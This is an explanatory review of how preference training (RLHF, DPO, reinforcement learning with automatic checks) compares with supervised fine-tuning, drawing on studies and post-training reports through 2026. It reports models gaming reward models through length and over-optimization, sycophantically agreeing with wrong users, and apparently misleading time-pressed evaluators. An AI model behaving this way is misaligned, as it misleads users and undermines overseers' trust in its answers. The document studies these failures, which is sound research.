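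The same thing can happen, more mildly, with real comparisons if other models wrote the answers. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on comparisons about safety. After DPO, only 55% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Adding SFT on safe answers from the same dataset, so that the model's answers started closer to those in the comparisons, raised DPO's share to 72%. When the model instead wrote new answers for a reward model to compare, two rounds of DPO raised the share to 99.7%, but the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

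Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) isolated the effect more cleanly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using IPO for both sides of the comparison. One version trained on a fixed set of answers, and the other on answers it generated during training, judged by a preference model trained on the same fixed set. They compared the two at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, since a model that has moved further from it has had more opportunity both to improve and to over-optimize.

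Training on fresh answers gave better results than training on fixed data on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena votes. The difference in peak performance was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The result is more convincing because Tang and colleagues searched for good settings for the fixed-data version but used one standard setting for the fresh-answer version. However, they judged the results with a preference model and did not try to match the amount of computing, which is higher when a model writes new answers.

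Neither the variety nor the quality of the fixed answers could explain the gap between training on fixed answers and training on fresh ones, and larger models did not close it. The models trained on fixed answers were better at telling which of two answers was preferable, but worse at writing good ones. Training on a fixed set of answers close to what the SFT model would write did help, and this resembles the first stage of training on fresh answers.

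### Why fresh answers help without new human judgements

It is surprising that fresh answers help, because all of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the original comparisons, and DPO can learn from those directly. The model in training generates the fresh answers and the reward model scores them, so this step adds no new human judgments. The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, implies that passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any.

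Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. Developers usually build the reward model and the language model from the same network, so one might expect little difference between the two methods.

The researchers nevertheless found an advantage for fresh answers. They trained Pythia models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, using DPO with identical settings and changing only the answers. In the version with fresh answers, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o preferred this version's summaries after the same number of training steps. Fresh answers also improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO on the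 same comparisons. When the researchers reduced the number of comparisons, the lead stayed at about 10 to 12 points.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, although more fresh answers should have helped further if they simply made it easier for training to find a good solution. The advantage also remained when all the answers in the original comparisons came from the SFT model, so it did not depend on a wide variety of comparisons.

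Their explanation is that judging is easier to learn than writing. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, and a fairly simple rule might likewise recognize a good summary even if writing one is complicated. With limited data, the reward model can learn the simple rule. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the ways of writing that are best under some simple rule, while DPO learns to write directly from the comparisons and has to choose among many more ways that fit them. In support of this, a separate reward model predicted preferences on new comparisons better than a DPO model did. Reward models much smaller than the model writing the summaries also picked summaries about as well as full-sized ones.

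If this is right, the benefit should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For summaries of only two words, fresh answers improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also replaced the usual preferences with scores on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE. A judge would then need to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Fresh answers did not help in this case.

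Both results fit the explanation but could have other causes. Any method has little room to improve a two-word summary. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had no access to the reference summary for a new post, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to be useful for training. Nearly all the experiments also concern one task, summarizing Reddit posts. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

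They predict that the advantage of fresh answers will grow on tasks that need longer planning, where the difficulty of writing an answer increases faster than the difficulty of judging one. The results of Xu and colleagues fit this prediction, since PPO beat DPO by much more in programming than in conversation. But the reward in their programming experiment came from test cases, so it was almost free of error, and a reward model trained on human comparisons cannot be that accurate.

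## Does being preferred mean being better?

In most of the comparisons that favored RLHF over SFT, people chose the answer they preferred, which is also what RLHF trains a model to write. This is fair in one respect, because OpenAI wanted its customers to find the models helpful, and asking people is a sensible way to check when a task, such as writing a letter or listing ideas, has no answer key. Labelers who had supplied none of InstructGPT's training data also preferred its answers, so it had learned more than the tastes of its own labelers.

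Comparing the two methods by human preference is also partly circular, because RLHF trains a model to produce answers people prefer, while SFT trains it to imitate demonstrations. Any mistake that most people make can therefore affect both the training and the evaluation. Suppose labelers tend to believe confident answers. The reward model learns to score confident answers highly, PPO makes the model more confident, and the people who judge the finished model prefer it for the same reason. Using new judges does not help if they make the same mistake.

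Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's true quality, what people with limited time think of it, and the score a reward model gives it. Human judges can notice when the score differs from people's opinion, but not when people's opinion differs from true quality. In that second case, a win rate will count the error as an improvement.

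### When the reward score and people's opinion differ

Training against a reward model for too long makes answers worse while their scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge the model at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6B reward model from the InstructGPT study in place of labelers. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimized a 1.2B language model against these models using either PPO or best-of-*n*.

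The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues expressed the amount of optimization as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point. The change in the gold score closely followed

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d* · (α − β · *d*)

PPO: *R*(*d*) = *d* · (α − β · log *d*)

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. For best-of-*n*, the score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 4, or picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from more would give a worse result. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

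Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Overoptimization also occurs with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends Gao and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to DPO-type methods, and finds that GPT-4's judgements follow the PPO formula quite accurately. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found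 an explicit law for the number of comparisons, so a developer cannot use their work to calculate how many to buy.

The gold model was trained on labelers' choices, so the experiment covers only the difference between a reward score and a human-like judge's preferences. Developers can catch this failure by asking people to judge the model during training, as OpenAI did with its Reddit summaries. A published win rate from human judges already includes any damage from over-optimization. The findings are therefore a strong reason to distrust reward scores as evidence of progress, but a weaker one to distrust human comparisons between RLHF and SFT.

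### Length

In OpenAI's 2020 study, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that length could explain far more. They used PPO to train 7B LLaMA models on three public sets of comparisons and grouped the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide. If PPO had improved the content of the answers, the reward should have risen within each band as well as overall.

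They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored what an answer said:

*r*(*y*) = 1 − | length(*y*) / *L* − 1 |

*L* is a target length. When *L* is 156 tokens, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, even if both are nonsense, so only the KL penalty keeps the model writing sensible text.

| Training comparisons | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Reward gain within length bands | Win rate against SFT, PPO | Win rate against SFT, length-only reward |
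|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, judged by people | 100 | 230 | 2% of the total | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, ranked by forum votes | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, generated automatically | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models in all three cases. On general questions, 98% of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers.

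The judges were language models prompted to imitate crowdworkers, and they may favor long answers even more than people do. But this bias cannot fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight SFT answers to each general question, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained with the length-only reward won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model had to give more descriptive answers to reach the target length because the KL penalty discourages repetition and padding.

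The main fault was in the reward models. The one for general questions correctly predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer and shorter answers were preferred about equally often, accuracy fell to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. Developers can limit this bias toward length by rescaling the rewards during PPO. Doing so cut the average answer to a general question from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked the shorter answers almost as much. On the conversations, however, answers from the rescaled version won only 41% of the time against those from ordinary PPO.

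Length also distorted the public rankings that developers used to compare their models. In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible, although its knowledge and ability had not changed.

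Their correction is much like the 2020 one, but also accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. It narrowed the range for the same GPT-4 model to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the ranking's correlation with the one from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Those votes are still preferences, so the closer match makes the test better at predicting what people like, which may not be what is correct.

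The models that fell furthest in the corrected ranking were open models trained with RLHF, while commercial models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly rose. This suggests that some open developers had tuned their models to the test's bias toward long answers. It is not evidence against RLHF in general, since the big companies also used it.

### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They first asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another group to rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and statements that contradicted the source material lowered it much less.

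The researchers then gave several models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked some of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed a larger share of the factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary answers, partly because they were shorter, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. A reward model trained on such judgements would penalize a model for expressing doubt, even when being cautious had made its answers more accurate.

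Assertiveness and overall ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that confidence caused the high ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2's 13B chat model sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but it differed from them in many ways besides its use of RLHF. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary. They also served as their own experts and acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

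### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

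The researchers tested whether human comparisons encourage this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published helpfulness data. GPT-4 labeled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which agreed more with the user's views. A regression using only these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. However, no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthfulness.

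"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

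Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy: giving biased feedback on a user's work, shifting answers towards a user's guess, and repeating a user's mistakes. Two of these increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must have contributed.

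### Are evaluators misled?

Wen and colleagues measured approval and correctness in the same experiment. They trained 7B models with PPO, using two reward models for questions about long stories and a simple automatic reward for programming. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators' error rates also rose, from 43% to 58% with one of the story reward models, from 41% to 48% with the other, and from 31% to 46% on programming.

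Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious problems in the code behind this result, which, read alone, looks like the best evidence that RLHF teaches models to persuade rather than to be right. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It never gave the reward models the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. It also cut short roughly a third of the programming prompts.

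Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, full stories and several other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas the original experiment had found no gain. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the other two experiments, so they have not shown that people would judge the improved model's answers correctly. Still, the original experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because it shows what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model can determine the correct answer.

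Evaluators who could earn a bonus for being right still misjudged more than 40% of the answers about stories that the model gave before any reinforcement learning. This result therefore does not depend on how the PPO models were trained. Guessing between the two options would have been wrong 50% of the time. Paid labelers who compare long or technical answers in a few minutes may do little better.

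### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

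The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users seemed to like the new version, and it did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

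This is the clearest deployed example of the circularity, because OpenAI trained and approved the model partly on what users liked. It is weaker evidence about the RLHF of 2022, which relied on paid labelers. Users who click thumbs-up may enjoy being told they are right about their own business plan or quarrel, in which a labeler has no stake. OpenAI's account is also an early assessment of its own mistake, and the company has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

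### Flattery in 2026

Current models still give way to users who are wrong, especially in long conversations. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a stubborn user who believes something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user produced a new argument at every turn, up to 25 turns. In a separate test it held to a stereotype instead. The table shows how often each model had endorsed the user's claim:

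| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model did not give the correct answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its score, though a human checker agreed with 88% of the verdicts in a sample. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the rates describe how the models behave under pressure rather than in everyday use. They also can't show which stage of training is responsible, because the developers do not release models from each stage.

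Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the responsible stage in three open models whose developers had published a version after each one. They used tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer when challenged, agrees with a user's stated opinion, or flatters users who ask for personal advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning |
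|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
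| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. SFT made a much larger difference to opinions and advice. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models and found that base models rarely gave up an answer when a user objected, while every fine-tuned version sometimes did. The results for base models are less certain because these models do not naturally hold conversations, so the results may depend on how researchers prompt them.

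The three models in the table learned from comparisons through DPO or a related method, so RLHF with PPO might have had a different effect. Assistants trained on human preferences often write some of the examples used for SFT. If they did so here, SFT may have passed on flattery from earlier preference tuning. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Language models did most of the judging in both tables above.

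### What developers can do about it

Better labelers are an obvious remedy. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, many examples and trained, knowledgeable labelers, much as OpenAI had arranged for its Reddit summaries. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people or giving labelers assistance. Combining judgements reduces random mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the group makes. To avoid shared mistakes, labelers need time, expertise or a way to check facts.

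Another approach replaces the single question of which answer is better with written criteria, often called a rubric. Results from Hosking and colleagues suggest that this helps only partly when people apply the criteria. In one check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. The answer was irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet the crowdworkers also marked it down for factual errors. They seem to have formed a general impression and let it affect their rating on every criterion.

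Written instructions can also change a reward model's scores. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. This led Claude 2's reward model to select answers that were less sycophantic. Much more improvement was possible. For the hardest misconceptions, when the ordinary reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers, its pick was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always recognized the truth.

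Developers can also mix several rewards, so that a model cannot do well by pleasing people alone. OpenAI says it rewards answers for being correct, safe, helpful, liked and consistent with its written principles. According to a reference in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, OpenAI also used a reward aimed specifically at sycophancy when it trained GPT-5. But developers still have to decide how much weight each reward gets. The GPT-4o update also used mixed rewards, and OpenAI weighted them badly while its tests showed that users were happy.

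### How much of the original advantage is in doubt?

Models trained on human preferences are clearly better than base models at doing what users ask. When a customer asks for a story about a frog and GPT-3 replies with more requests for stories, any rater can see that it didn't do the task.

The size of the advantage over SFT is less certain, mainly because some of it may come from longer answers. Nobody has published a length-controlled version of InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the SFT model. If length accounted for a third of that advantage on the Bradley–Terry scale, as it roughly did for the Reddit summaries, the win rate at equal length would be about 66%, and if it accounted for half, about 62%. In AlpacaFarm, where the advantage was smaller and PPO more than doubled the length of the answers, removing half of the advantage would leave a win rate of about 56%. The experiments by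 Singhal and colleagues suggest that even less might remain in some cases, but they used small models and simulated judges, and their reward model for general questions was barely better than chance once length was balanced. PPO's summaries, by contrast, beat SFT's at every length.

Flattery probably explains less of the advantage, because Yang and colleagues found that SFT models flatter users nearly as much as preference-tuned ones. The 2022 models may have been different, however, and no study has estimated how much a confident tone contributed. Win rates also don't measure the loss of variety in a model's answers.

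The findings count most against the idea that a higher win rate means more accurate answers. People can prefer an answer because it is longer, more confident or more agreeable, and they often lack the time to check whether it is right. Showing that a model is more accurate requires tests with known answers, and the early RLHF models, InstructGPT and text-davinci-003, had mixed results on those tests.

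## Has training on human preferences kept its place in later recipes?

Training on comparisons kept its place in the best-documented recipes of 2024 and 2025, but language models increasingly replaced people as the judges. Several of these recipes used DPO instead of PPO, and developers added a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark. SFT usually still comes first.

Developers of leading models disclose little about post-training, the training that follows the base model. In November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data, as Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) note in *Tülu 3*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open developers who publish scores after each stage. Commercial developers may rely more on human feedback than open developers do. OpenAI, for example, trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which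 it later withdrew, partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### Llama 3: human comparisons without PPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, labelers talked with the latest models and compared two answers at every turn. They rated how much better the preferred answer was on a four-level scale, and sometimes edited it to improve it further. Meta's researchers trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. They fine-tuned the base model on the chosen answers and other examples, then applied DPO using the newest comparisons.

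The Interconnects newsletter article *frontier model post training* counts four such rounds for Nvidia's Nemotron. It suggests that developers work in rounds mostly for practical reasons, since annotation companies deliver comparisons in batches and short training runs let developers check progress.

Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Meta doesn't report how carefully it tuned PPO, and Xu and colleagues found that PPO's results can depend heavily on its settings.

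Llama 3 used human comparisons twice, first to train the reward model that selected examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then in direct preference optimization (DPO). Meta's account of the method doesn't give scores with and without DPO. Even that test would understate what the comparisons contributed, because the SFT model had already learned something from them. Llama 3 is good evidence that a large developer still thought human comparisons were worth buying in 2024, but it doesn't show how much they improved the model.

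For programming, Meta could get feedback more easily, by running the model's solutions against tests. Training the largest model on its own solutions did not help and could make it worse, so the researchers tested the solutions and let the model revise those that failed. They used only the examples that passed every check for supervised fine-tuning. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

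### Tülu 3: scores after each stage

Tülu 3, an open project from the Allen Institute for AI, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. For DPO, several models wrote a total of four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the researchers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The researchers trained the 8B model on 271,409 such pairs.

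Lambert and colleagues tested the models after each stage. The average in this table covers 12 tests, including those listed below it:

| Test | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: final | 70B: SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference of a model judge) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
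| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT, and its largest effect was on AlpacaEval. Without that test, the average gain from DPO falls from 4.1 points to 2.6 for the 8B model, and from 3.6 to 1.8 for the 70B model. The AlpacaEval gain may also overstate the benefit to users, because a version of GPT-4 judges the responses in the test and GPT-4o judged those in the training comparisons. The two models probably favor some of the same kinds of responses, just as InstructGPT's labelers and evaluators did.

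The 8B model's MATH score rose by more than 10 points after DPO. Shared tastes can't explain gains like this, because answers in mathematics are right or wrong. The 405B model's MATH score, however, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, while its AlpacaEval score rose from 30.4 to 49.8. Safety scores fell after DPO at all three sizes.

The final stage did little for the 8B and 70B averages, with overall gains of 0.4 points or zero. These gains are hard to distinguish from chance, because the average varied by 0.3 points at 8B and 2.6 at 70B when the researchers repeated SFT with different random seeds. The stage helped on some of the skills it targeted, adding 3.3 points on GSM8K at 8B and 7.4 on MATH at 405B.

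DPO benefited from extra data, including prompts that the SFT stage had not used and answers from other models. A fairer baseline would have been the SFT model trained further on only the preferred answers, which would have shown whether the rejected ones helped. Olmo 3 later reported a version of this test.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

The last stage of Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program replaces the reward model. For mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for instructions it checks conditions such as the number of paragraphs. The model receives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

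Many later projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for this kind of training. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a common version gives each answer *yᵢ* the learning signal

*A*ᵢ = *r*(*x*, *yᵢ*) − average reward of the group

If the model writes eight answers to a problem, and the two correct ones score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each answer's signal is its score minus that average, which is +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

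DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made such rewards the main part of its post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. For R1-Zero, the company skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to a large base model, rewarding correct answers and the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 15% to more than 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with SFT on thousands of worked examples and ran another round of SFT later.

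DeepSeek still used preferences to train R1 on requests with no answer to check. In the last stage of training, it added reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used an earlier DeepSeek model to judge the comparisons for helpfulness. It limited the preference rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training encouraged the model to exploit them. This stage raised R1's AlpacaEval score by about 25 points and its ArenaHard score by about 17, but its mathematics and coding scores changed much less. Preferences mainly affected how well judges liked the answers, and R1 already had most of its reasoning ability before this stage.

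### Olmo 3: comparisons without a judge

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers note that most recent open recipes for such models left out preference tuning, because developers saw it as a way to match people's values rather than to improve reasoning. The researchers restored the stage. For each of 200,000 prompts, they took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. Neither people nor a language model compared the individual answers.

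Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse, but DPO on such answers still improved it when each was paired with a worse one. The Tülu 3 scores lack this kind of comparison. It is strong evidence that training against bad answers can add something that imitation cannot. It is not evidence for training on human preferences, because no people chose between the answers.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, precise instructions and general conversation. Programs checked the answers where they could, and a language model judged the rest. These are some of the scores for the 32B model:

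| Test | SFT | DPO | After 750 steps of RL | After 2,300 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved the model's mathematics, logic and programming, and raised its AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points. The AlpacaEval gain had disappeared by the end of the longer reinforcement learning run, even though the run included some general conversation. Scores on mathematics, instruction following and safety kept rising, so a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would wrongly conclude that the two stages after SFT had achieved nothing.

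The loss does not always occur. Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model went from 43.9 on AlpacaEval after SFT to 50.6 after DPO and 52.1 after reinforcement learning. DPO can also have a benefit that its own scores do not reflect. Olmo 3 reports that reinforcement learning gained more after DPO than directly after SFT.

Choosing the preferred answer by the size of the model that wrote it can also teach unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs from the large and small Qwen models and another 125,000 that a GPT model had judged. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training on only the Qwen pairs, so having a judge seems to have helped,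 even though it was not a person. Yang and colleagues found much smaller increases in sycophancy for Olmo 3 after preference tuning, so the size of the effect probably depends on the test.

### Why success on checkable tasks is not evidence for RLHF

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks and RLHF can use almost the same algorithm, but they optimize different things. RLHF's reward model estimates what people would choose, and it is often wrong. A program that compares a numerical answer with the correct one makes far fewer mistakes, so developers can train against it for longer before the model starts to gain reward without getting better.

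The Olmo 3 researchers removed the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning and report that this caused no over-optimization. They stopped after 2,300 steps because they ran out of computing, while performance was still improving. OpenAI's summarization team, by contrast, had to stop early to avoid over-optimization. (Automatic checks can also fail, for instance when a faulty program passes an incomplete set of tests.)

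Better mathematics scores after reinforcement learning show that the algorithm can make good use of an accurate reward. They don't show whether people's preferences are an accurate reward for helpfulness, or whether reinforcement learning uses those preferences better than DPO does. The failures of reward models are also not a reason to avoid reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Two studies from 2025 are easy to mistake for evidence about human preferences. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on a card game and a street-navigation task. The card game involved combining four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse. The navigation task gave a similar result.

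A program supplied the reward in both tasks, so neither used human preferences. The SFT examples also all followed one set of rules, so they did little to teach the model that the rules could change. Reinforcement learning still needed SFT first, because without it the base model did not reliably produce answers in a form the program could score.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that when reinforcement learning and SFT reached the same performance on a new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task. A model that learns from its own answers tends to find a solution close to what it already does, whereas demonstrations can pull it towards a distant one.

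The researchers also constructed SFT examples that kept this divergence as small as possible, in a simplified task where they could work out the ideal examples. SFT on these examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The model kept its abilities because it stayed close to its starting point, which usually happens with reinforcement learning but can also happen with SFT. The reinforcement learning again rewarded correct answers. The result might extend to RLHF, which also trains on the model's own answers, but InstructGPT gives reason for doubt because it lost more of some earlier abilities with ordinary PPO than with SFT.

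### Specialist models in 2026

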